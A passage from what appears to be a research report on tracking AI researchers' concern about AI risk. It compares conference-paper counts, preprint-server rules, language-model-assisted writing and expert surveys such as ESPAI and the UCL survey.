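Changes in composition can also hide a change within a group. If the veterans' rate had fallen from 2% to 1%, the total would still have risen from 3.2% to 5.2%. The formula gives −0.6 points within groups and +2.6 from composition. Someone who saw only the total would report growing concern and miss that the veterans were losing interest.

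The result depends on the groups, and the formula fails for people who appear in only one of the years, because they have no rate in the other. A version for individuals treats them separately:

change in total = change among stayers + entrants' share × (entrants' rate − stayers' late rate) − leavers' share × (leavers' rate − stayers' early rate)

Suppose the overall rate rises from 2% to 6%, while the stayers' rate rises from 2% to 3%. Entrants write 60% of the late papers and have a rate of 8%. Leavers write half of the early papers and have the same 2% rate as the stayers. The stayers then account for 1 point of the 4-point rise, or a quarter of it. The entrants account for 0.6 × (8 − 3) = 3 points, and the leavers for none.

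AI safety has had a large turnover of this kind. For the three-conference count, a program searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, which included companies such as Google DeepMind. A language model then checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a confirmed match, compared with 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The 2019 share is uncertain because it is based on only nine papers, but even the low end of its Wilson interval (27% to 81%) is well above 16%. The listed organisations and funders published or supported 30 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, but account for only 15% of the growth in safety papers.

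These figures also count against one of Ren's explanations. If the hope of a safety grant were drawing researchers in, papers that credit a safety funder should have become more common, but they have become less so. Open Philanthropy, the largest such funder, appears in the acknowledgments of only 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers, and the next philanthropic funder on the list appears in 10. The search misses about a tenth of the organisations it looks for, and it can't detect researchers who applied for a grant and were turned down. Prestige, or the field's wide shift to language models, seems a better explanation for most of the newcomers.

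It is less clear whether the newcomers are new to research. An author from outside the listed organisations may be a student with a first paper, or a computer vision researcher with fifteen years' experience who turned to language models in 2023. The student is part of a composition effect, but the vision researcher changed subject. To tell them apart, a tracker needs each author's earlier papers, which public catalogues often record badly. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked 20 author records from OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, and found errors in 9, mostly because the catalogue had merged people with similar names. A merged record can make a beginner look like a veteran, so some of the composition effect would be wrongly attributed to people who changed. Checking a few hundred authors by hand would be more useful than matching a hundred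 thousand by program.

### Rules about what researchers can publish

In October 2025 arXiv tightened its rules for computer science. Authors can now post a review article or position paper only after a journal or conference has accepted it through peer review, according to arXiv's announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that authors must supply proof of acceptance. arXiv presented this as a change of practice rather than policy, in response to a flood of reviews written with language models.

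The rule change affects some subjects far more than others. Elazar and Antoniak had a language model sort about 138,000 computer science preprints from 2020 to 2025 into reviews (including position papers) and everything else. Reviews made up 49.2% of the preprints in arXiv's Computers and Society category, 15.8% in AI, 5.7% in machine learning and 2.4% in computer vision. Among OpenAlex topics, "Safety Research" had the highest share, at 59.7%. That topic may not match frontier safety, and when one of them checked 20 papers, 2 had the wrong topic. Still, the rule clearly most affects writing that argues about the dangers of AI.

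Suppose a server receives 20,000 preprints a year, 1,000 of them on AI safety. Reviews make up 60% of the safety preprints and 10% of the rest. If every review disappeared, safety's share would drop from 5% to 2.3%. If half of the reviews were accepted by a journal or conference and then posted, it would be 3.7%. Measurements of stance could be distorted more, because position papers are where researchers are most likely to say outright that a risk is serious or overblown. Conference counts might rise if researchers who can no longer post position papers directly start submitting them to conferences.

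arXiv has since gone further. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a limit on how much anyone can submit in any subject from 1 October 2026, after submissions had doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, gives the details: two submissions a month and three active at a time, with rejected ones included. Avasthi also notes that submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. With growth that uneven, the choice of denominator can reverse a result. If safety preprints had tripled, their share of everything on arXiv would have risen by about half, while their share of the AI category would have fallen by half.

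Other servers have their own rules. Cohen (2026), who directs the social science server SocArXiv, reports that it turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI for about three months from November 2025. A chart of such papers on SocArXiv will therefore show a gap that winter.

A tracker can avoid mistaking a rule change for a change in views by marking every rule change on its chart and comparing the affected texts with similar ones outside the rule. For arXiv in 2025, that means tracking ordinary research papers separately from reviews, and computer science separately from statistics, where the rule didn't apply. Having the submissions that moderators reject would be better still, but Elazar and Antoniak asked for that data and didn't get it.

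The choice of venues affects a corpus even when no venue changes its rules. Silva found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability, which the machine learning conferences rarely cover. If a corpus added FAccT halfway through its period, ethics researchers would seem to have become more interested in accountability, even if their views had not changed. Reporting each venue separately would avoid this mistake.

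Companies can also choose not to publish, and Strauss and colleagues found signs that this had begun by 2024. The effect on the conference counts is probably small. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, 107 have authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic, so even if all three companies had published nothing, the total would have dropped by no more than a tenth. The risk is greater for the rarest subjects. The count includes only nine papers on the control of untrusted models, so if one company kept such research internal, the subject could seem to disappear. Comparing each company's conference papers with the reports on its own website, year by year, would show whether its research had stopped or only moved.

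### Text that a language model helped to write

Authors now use language models for much of their wording. The highest and newest estimate comes from biomedicine. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) examined nearly 1.2 million papers. They started with 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release and could appear in a paper on any subject, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". For each word, they extended its 2018–2022 trend to predict how many papers would contain it if nobody used a language model.

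By December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against a predicted 33%. The gap of 17 points understates the use of language models, because a third of the assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. A better minimum is

assisted share ≥ (observed − predicted) / (1 − predicted)

which gives 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. This would be the exact share if every assisted abstract contained "these". Since many don't, Holzwarth and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a larger set, and tried sets of different sizes until they found the highest figure that was still statistically stable. It came to 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. Both figures include papers in which a model only polished some sentences.

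Estimates for computer science are lower, partly because they use a stricter criterion. Elazar and Antoniak estimated how many abstracts a model had generated, using a method based on word frequencies and a commercial detector, Pangram. The first method wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of reviews from before ChatGPT, so they applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. For peer reviews, the best-known estimate is by Weixin Liang and colleagues. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites it along with an earlier estimate for biomedical abstracts by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues.

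| Texts | Period | Estimated share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in reviews for the EMNLP conference | 2023 | 16.9% substantially changed by a model | Liang and colleagues |
| Computer science abstracts, reviews excluded | 2023 | 6.2% (word frequencies), 2.7% (detector) | Elazar and Antoniak |
| Computer science abstracts, reviews excluded | 2025 | 18.9% (word frequencies), 23.3% (detector) | Elazar and Antoniak |
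| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Kobak and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | Holzwarth and colleagues |

The levels are uncertain. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares published estimates and puts the share at about 10% for all papers from 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues find five times that share in full biomedical papers from the same year. But every study that covers several years finds a steep rise. The review figure dates from the first year after ChatGPT, so the current one is very likely higher. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, finds the fastest growth in computer science. It also gives higher estimates for papers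 in crowded research areas, and AI safety has become one.

A language model that polishes a paper won't change its subject, but it may well change its framing, such as how strongly it presents a problem. A study of 17 million papers, which *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* also cites, found that writing in computer science and engineering had become more hyperbolic since 2023. Authors also seem to use models more in the sections where framing matters. In biomedical samples of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of assistance in 68% of passages from discussion sections, where authors talk about limits and consequences, and in 32% of passages from methods sections.

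Writing tools also make researchers' wording more alike. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people don't speak English natively contained far fewer of the marker words than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the difference had nearly disappeared. This supports Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's suspicion that writing tools explain some of the growing similarity between safety and ethics abstracts.

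The cleanest test would be to have a language model polish several thousand abstracts from before ChatGPT, label the originals and the polished versions with the same codebook, and compare the labels. Suppose polishing adds a mention of harm to 2% of the abstracts that had none, and 60% of authors now polish. The share of abstracts that mention harm would then rise by about one percentage point, which is more than the whole change Silva measured in safety abstracts. The result would depend on the model and the prompt, so the test needs several of each. Two earlier studies that relied on such imitations reached different estimates of the share of model-written text in the same computer science abstracts, 35% and 18%.

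This problem can't be fully corrected, because language models also affect how people write. Some writers now avoid words like "delves", and others may be absorbing the vocabulary of the models they talk to. Either habit would make it harder to say what an abstract from 2026 would have looked like without language models.

### When authors follow custom

Economics has a small, well-documented example of this problem. Many economics papers thank a research assistant, and if AI were replacing assistants, these thanks should become rarer. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used language models to read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued from 2018 to October 2026. The share that thanked an assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% after it.

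Wallsten doesn't conclude that economists hired fewer assistants, because credits also depend on whom authors think they ought to thank. Some details fit a change of custom better than a change in hiring. Papers that still thank any assistants name as many as before. In the asset pricing programme, the share of papers crediting assistants was 10 points lower in 2025 and 2026 than before, yet none of the 2026 papers reported using AI. In a small series on statistical methods, only 2 of the 28 papers from 2026 thanked an assistant, while 8 mentioned AI. But the same researchers thanked assistants in 39% of their other papers that year, so they hadn't stopped using assistants or thanking them.

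A sentence about harm in an AI abstract is much like a line of thanks. It costs the author little, and colleagues' habits influence whether it appears. Wallsten's checks therefore carry over well:

- **The same authors before and after.** Authors who published in both periods thanked assistants three to five points less often after ChatGPT, a slightly larger fall than in the whole set. A change in who publishes at the NBER can't explain that.
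- **More than one baseline.** Credits peaked in 2021 and 2022. Against 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall is 2 to 2.5 points and only borderline significant. A study of AI risk that started in an unusual year would face the same trouble.
- **A wider definition.** Some authors may thank a "predoctoral fellow" for work they once credited to a research assistant. Counting such fellows too, the fall was still 3.6 points, so a change of title explains little of it.

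Wallsten also warns that papers appear long after the research, so even a real change in hiring would show up late. The statements about AI have the same weakness as the thanks. About one NBER paper in twenty now contains one, far below the share of biomedical papers that show signs of language model use. Economists may use these tools less than biologists do, but probably not that much less, and many may leave the statement out because nobody around them includes one.

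## Do the texts agree with what researchers say in surveys?

The texts agree with the surveys only partly. In surveys, most researchers see at least a small chance of catastrophe from AI and want more safety research, yet only 1–2% of conference papers in the same years were about frontier safety. Surveys also record doubts and worries that rarely appear in abstracts. The surveys seem to contradict one another too, but much of the contradiction comes from question wording.

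### A 5% risk and a 3% worry

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The team wrote to everyone they could find, reached 18,459 working addresses in October 2023, and received 2,778 replies. This was the third wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

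The other result comes from a survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 arXiv authors with preprints in four AI categories, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% wrote about existential risk. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology whose dangers lie in how people use it.

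The two figures are compatible because one is a probability and the other is a share of people. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks mass unemployment is nearly certain could sensibly write "jobs" on the UCL form, and would then look worried about extinction in one survey but not in the other.

An open question that allows only one answer also makes every worry look rare. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios. Misinformation made up only 8.8% of the UCL answers, yet disinformation was among the top three harms when the UCL team let people tick items on a list. Low shares like this one, including the 3.4% for extinction, therefore don't mean that researchers dismiss the risk.

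The UCL categories lower the figure further because they separate existential risk from related concerns, much of which ESPAI's extinction question covers. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, including existential risk, alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These four add up to 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one of them, since the team could give an answer up to three categories. A fair summary is that between 3% and 10% of researchers put something like loss of control at the top of their list.

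Question wording also affects ESPAI's results. Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question and gave each respondent one at random.

| What causes extinction or severe disempowerment | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

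Losing control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. But respondents gave it a median probability twice as high. The means differed by 3.2 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which version of the question. Naming a cause seems to have made the danger easier to picture, as Entman would expect of a frame.

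Much larger shifts are possible. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower when they first saw example odds of rare events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written to defend the survey, Grace replies that this effect has appeared only once, and that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right about the 5% median, but it is less reassuring about the precision of any single number.

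### Who answered

Besides criticising the wording, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI treats researchers as experts with privileged access to the future, and that asking them for a probability hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly suggested that the survey may lean towards alarm.

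The charge of hiding diversity is the weakest of these, because Grace and colleagues report the spread of answers at length. On the main extinction question, the mean was 16 percent and the standard deviation was 23 points. The complaint about expertise is stronger, and they largely concede it, writing that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting and that changes in wording produce large changes in answers.

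Grace has several good replies to the charge of alarmism. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few people could have joined because of concern about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone left in protest. The strongest reply is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. If committed worriers were driving the result, this group's median should have been lower.

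AI Impacts also makes the same criticism of the UCL survey, putting its response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The two figures count different groups. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 completed it (5.3%), and the team kept 4,260 for analysis (4.3%). ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, and 14% reached the last question. It is therefore fair to compare roughly 15% with 7.6%, or 14% with 5.3%. ESPAI's response rate was two to three times as high, probably partly because it offered $50, whereas the UCL team paid nothing.

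Still, 85% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply, and a modest difference between them and the rest would matter. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose the share among those who stayed silent was x. The median for everyone falls below 5% once

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × x < 50%

which happens when x is under 48.6%. A gap of nine points between people who answer surveys and people who don't is easy to imagine. The median would then be a little below 5%, perhaps 2% or 3%, which would change the headline but not the broad picture.

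The direction of the bias is also unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. Grace found that researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risk estimates, which would make ESPAI's figures slightly too low. Women also replied less often, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

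*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows the effect of strong self-selection. It put a close variant of ESPAI's question to a Harvard audience that had come to hear about the subject, and the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band. The paper acknowledges that adding the word "unimpeded" to the question and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap with ESPAI. But ESPAI can't have a self-selection effect that large, because the researchers who had barely thought about the topic would then have given noticeably different answers from the rest.

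Grace's team and the UCL team disagree more about what to ask researchers than about what researchers think. In her list of limitations, Grace writes that it is unclear what respondents picture when they read "extremely bad outcomes", and that researchers commonly seem more worried about problems other than extinction, which is close to the UCL finding.

### Worries that don't become papers

The open-ended UCL question is the better match for text analysis because both show what people bring up without prompting. But the worries respondents listed look quite different from those in the conference record.

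| Main worry in 2024 | Share of UCL answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Deskilling | 2.3% |

Deskilling was the main worry in 2.3% of the survey answers, but only 0.06% of the 2025 papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched were about threats to cognition or mental health. Conference papers tend to cover problems that researchers have methods for, and machine learning researchers have benchmarks for jailbreaks but almost none for the gradual loss of users' writing skills.

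ESPAI found a similar gap between concern and work. After reading a short version of the argument that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Someone with those views would take the danger seriously but have little reason to write a safety paper.

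Researchers also wanted more safety research before the boom in it began. In the 2023 wave, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise such research more, up slightly from 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, had already found that a strong majority favoured prioritising it, when safety's share of conference papers was under 1%. Anyone tracking only papers would have concluded that researchers didn't care about safety research, though most apparently wanted others to do it.

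Grace and colleagues tried two versions of the survey question, one of which added work on bias to the examples of safety research, and the answers were statistically indistinguishable. The definition matters much more when counting papers, where a broad one multiplied safety's share in 2022 by nine.

Texts and surveys differ most in how much scepticism they show. Only 1.4% of the stances that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh coded in papers contested a risk or a countermeasure. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 54.7% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents may have had the general public in mind, so this isn't the same as denying the risks. Even so, there is a good deal of doubt in the field that few people publish. In the UCL answers, more researchers named hype as their main worry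 than named existential risk.

Many researchers also hold hopes and fears at once. In ESPAI, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 40.9% of them as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits (cited in O'Donovan and colleagues). A codebook that allows each author one stance would have to count these people as either hopeful or fearful.

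Vocabulary adds to the mismatch. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. A keyword list built from the safety literature would miss most people who have the same concerns but never learned the terms used there.

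The UCL team first tried the topic model BERTopic on the written answers and found it unhelpful. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, repeated rounds of hand coding captured the breadth of the answers better. A language model with a codebook might do well on such short texts today, but somebody would still have to read a good sample first to learn that "hype" and "public understanding" needed their own categories.

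### Two waves and a rising curve

Testing whether researchers' beliefs and papers change together requires asking the same survey question at several dates. ESPAI comes closest, with waves in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that repeat most questions word for word. Its measure of progress is high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

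| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar from AI advances | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of extinction or similar from AI advances | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Safety's share of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The forecast date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by one year between 2016 and 2022. Estimates of extinction risk did not change, and they fell on the more general question about long-run outcomes. In the one interval with both survey and text evidence, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner and wrote 50% more safety papers, but did not become more pessimistic.

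The flat line is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, so the half-point rise in the mean is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. The median is also slow to change because people answer in round numbers. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents answer below 5%, 25 answer exactly 5%, and 35 answer higher. If ten of the least worried changed their answers to 50%, the median would still be 5%.

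The 13-year shift is more reliable, but it is smaller than the effect of wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event as the automation of all tasks, the date was 2116, about 70 years later than for tasks. Respondents also gave much later dates when asked how likely the event was by a given year than when asked in which year it would reach a given probability. Each wave mixed these two forms equally, so the difference between them doesn't explain the trend. Comparisons between surveys that mixed them differently would be unreliable.

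The biggest problem with the comparison is that most of the growth in safety papers came after the 2023 survey wave, so the surveys can't show whether researchers became more worried as they wrote more about safety. Shorter timelines may have pushed people into the field, since the forecasts moved just before the number of papers did. But ChatGPT could equally have caused both changes, and two survey dates aren't enough to separate these explanations. The comparison does show that attention to safety can rise without a matching rise in stated risk, so we can't infer one from the other.

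Differences between survey waves may also reflect who responded. Grace and colleagues expanded from two venues to six in 2023, and in each wave they contacted people who had published the year before, so the waves contain mostly different people. They checked the NeurIPS and ICML authors separately and found very similar opinions, so the change in respondents is unlikely to have had a large effect.

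AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth wave of the survey in 2024. In July 2025, Grace told AlexChalk (2025) in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the results should be out soon. They do not seem to have appeared since, so the latest published wave predates reasoning models, coding agents and most of the safety literature.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a better design for this purpose. It repeatedly surveys one panel of more than 300 experts, so a change in the average can come from people changing their minds. Only some are AI researchers; others work in economics or policy. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median panellist expected AI to be comparable to a technology of the century by 2040. But the panellists disagreed widely. A quarter gave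 AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous questions in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November 2026. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey had expected that kind of achievement around 2050. Surveys record what researchers believe at the time, and in this field those beliefs go out of date quickly, even on the subjects respondents know best.

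### Faster, slower or stop

Survey questions about the pace of AI may be the most useful for detecting alarm, because the answers show what researchers want rather than what they predict. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

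In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Somewhat or much slower progress was the choice of 34.7%, while 26.9% chose the current speed and 38.4% chose somewhat or much faster. In the UCL survey a year later, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten disagreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

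The survey questions are too different for the figures of 35%, 40% and over 50% to show a trend. ESPAI respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear that a rival would race ahead. The UCL statement describes an extreme, so someone content with the present speed could disagree with it. The 2026 result concerns only frontier development, and a researcher who wants OpenAI to slow down may be happy for medical imaging to speed up.

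Survey results depend on the answer options as well as the question. Field's 2025 survey asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across the board. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces the four options: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents could not choose "at the present speed", so someone who would have picked that in ESPAI had to lean toward a faster or slower option.

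Researchers may well have become more cautious since 2023, given how much AI systems have changed. Testing this would require repeating ESPAI's one-line question on speed, with the same wording, among authors from the same venues.

### What company researchers say outside their papers

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, warns that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then develop faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace that development. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

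The statement has a nearly complete frame in Entman's sense. The problem is an acceleration beyond human control, the cause is competitive pressure on companies and countries, and the remedy is a set of tools for slowing down together. It assigns no blame, which may be one reason so many people could sign it. It also names no victims, so applying Silva's rule for safety abstracts would record no harm to people.

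Signatures are a poor measure of how common a view is, because no one knows how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign. Signing can also be easier at some employers than at others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so a junior researcher at one of those companies ran little risk by signing too. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, answered anonymously.

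The request is also milder than the headlines about it. Signatories want the option to slow down, and someone who hopes never to use it could still sign. The 76 personal comments show how much their views vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the situation to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wants to go slower now, while Christian Ryan of Anthropic stresses the liberties of the free world. A coder who gave every signatory the same stance would be wrong about many of them.

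Interviews can reveal such differences. Field spoke to 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical of runaway acceleration than those at companies. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that people at top AI companies worry more about the automation of their own job than of any other. The interviews were about this subject and the participants were not a random sample, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what the average NeurIPS author thinks.

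Surveys suggest that the underlying belief is older than the statement. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Each time, the median answer was that the argument had an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. The idea became a public demand once the companies began to say it was near. A text tracker would record that as a sudden shift in framing, but researchers may have come to see the danger as more urgent with little change in whether they believed in it.

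A conference corpus would contain hardly any of this, because the leading companies produce few of the safety papers and papers leave little room for views on what governments should do. Public statements and comments are worth collecting separately, with each person's employer recorded.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Researchers also form an impression of their field from reading the texts, and that impression can be badly wrong. Julian Michael and colleagues tested such impressions in the NLP Community Metasurvey, which 480 people from natural language processing completed in May and June 2022. The survey was aimed at people with at least two recent papers at the main venues. About 5% of that group took part, making up 327 of the 480 respondents. For each disputed claim, respondents gave their own opinion and guessed how many others would agree.

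Of the respondents, 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but they had guessed that 47% would. They underestimated how many of them thought linguistic structure was necessary. Scaling was the fashionable position and looked more popular than it was, presumably because its supporters published more and got more attention.

The same survey found that 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, when few conference papers covered frontier safety, so anyone who judged the field by its proceedings would have greatly underestimated how common this view was.

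ESPAI includes a weaker version of this test. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. 10% answered "a lot", 46% "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Yet the forecasts ranged from a few years to never, so many of those who thought their views were typical must have been wrong, though these answers don't show in which direction.

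Expert impressions may be a poor check on text analysis. A chart of framing may look right to people in the field only because it matches what they have read, which is the same text used to make the chart.

### Asking language models instead

Surveying researchers takes months, so language models, which answer in seconds, have been tried as respondents. In a November 2026 test, 241 language models received the extinction question. That is more than the 149 researchers who answered it in 2022, but the models can't substitute for the researchers.

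The models are not 241 separate opinions. Developers release families of models with much the same training, and train them on much the same public text. Suppose that the 241 came from 24 developers, about ten each, and that answers from one developer's models had a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula for clustered samples gives

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = 241 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 44

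where n is the number of models, m the number per developer and ρ the correlation. Even 44 is generous, since the formula treats the developers as independent of one another.

A more basic problem is that the source of a model's answers is unclear. ESPAI's 5% has been in newspapers since January 2024, so a model may give that number because it appeared in the training data. Developers also train their models in how to discuss contentious subjects. The answers therefore mix what people have published with company policy, and a change between two generations of models could come from either. Such a test might be an inexpensive way to study how the written record presents extinction, or how developers want their products to discuss it, but it provides no information about researchers who never wrote anything down.

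People can check a language model's label for an abstract by reading the abstract, but they can check its guess about what researchers believe only by asking the researchers.

### What surveys and texts each measure well

Surveys and text analyses rarely cover the same years because of the money and time involved. Grace estimates that paying respondents costs about $100,000 per survey wave, and the last published wave is three years old. Labelling a year of abstracts with a language model costs very little. The main expense is the human check, which might take each reader two or three weeks a year.

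| | Surveys | Text analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Measures best | Beliefs, wishes, and doubts that people don't publish | What researchers work on, and how they present it to colleagues |
| Cost | High: payments, reminders, testing of questions | Low for the labels, moderate for the human check |
| Frequency | Every few years, with long delays before publication | Every conference, as soon as papers appear |
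| The past | Impossible to ask about afterwards | Possible for any year whose texts survive |
| Coverage | Many kinds of researcher, but only the 5% to 15% who reply | Every accepted paper, but no one who writes about something else |
| Main bias | Wording of the question, and who chooses to reply | Custom, reviewers, venue rules, and errors in the labels |
| Changes in individuals | Good, if the same panel answers again | Possible for authors who keep publishing, though their subjects may change |
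| Scepticism about risk | Visible when someone asks | Nearly invisible |

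## Can changes in framing predict where the field goes next?

Nobody has yet shown that a change in how researchers frame risk predicts what they will study later. The written record helps forecast which topics will grow, but in recent tests these forecasts were barely more accurate than extending past counts in a straight line. The written record is weaker evidence of which dangers researchers will take seriously, and weaker still of what AI systems will be able to do.

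### Topics, worries and capabilities

Text is best suited to forecasting topics, because the outcome also depends on what researchers write. For example, anyone can later check whether interpretability makes up a larger share of ICLR papers in 2028 by counting them.

Surveys are the right tool for predicting which risks researchers will take seriously. The number of safety papers grew between 2022 and 2023, but the Expert Survey on Progress in AI didn't find the rise in worry that a forecast based on that growth would have predicted.

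Papers are weak evidence of future capabilities. Benchmark scores are more direct evidence, because a frame such as "models may deceive their testers" doesn't measure how capable the models are. Language models trained on much of the scientific literature have also forecast poorly. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 and tested six models on those that came after their training data ended. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, no model scored above 53%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The best model, GPT-5.4, picked the right technical route from four options 79% of the time, so a lack of scientific knowledge probably wasn't the main problem.

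All six models also guessed dates that were too late, by 5 to 36 months on average. This is partly because every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026, which left far more room to guess too late than too early. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

### The role a topic plays in an abstract

*Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics* (Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues, 2016) is the closest thing to a test of whether framing predicts where a field goes next. It examines whether the role a topic plays in abstracts helps predict the topic's growth. A topic can serve as background, objective, data, design, method, result or conclusion, and the same topic can be the objective of one paper and the method of another.

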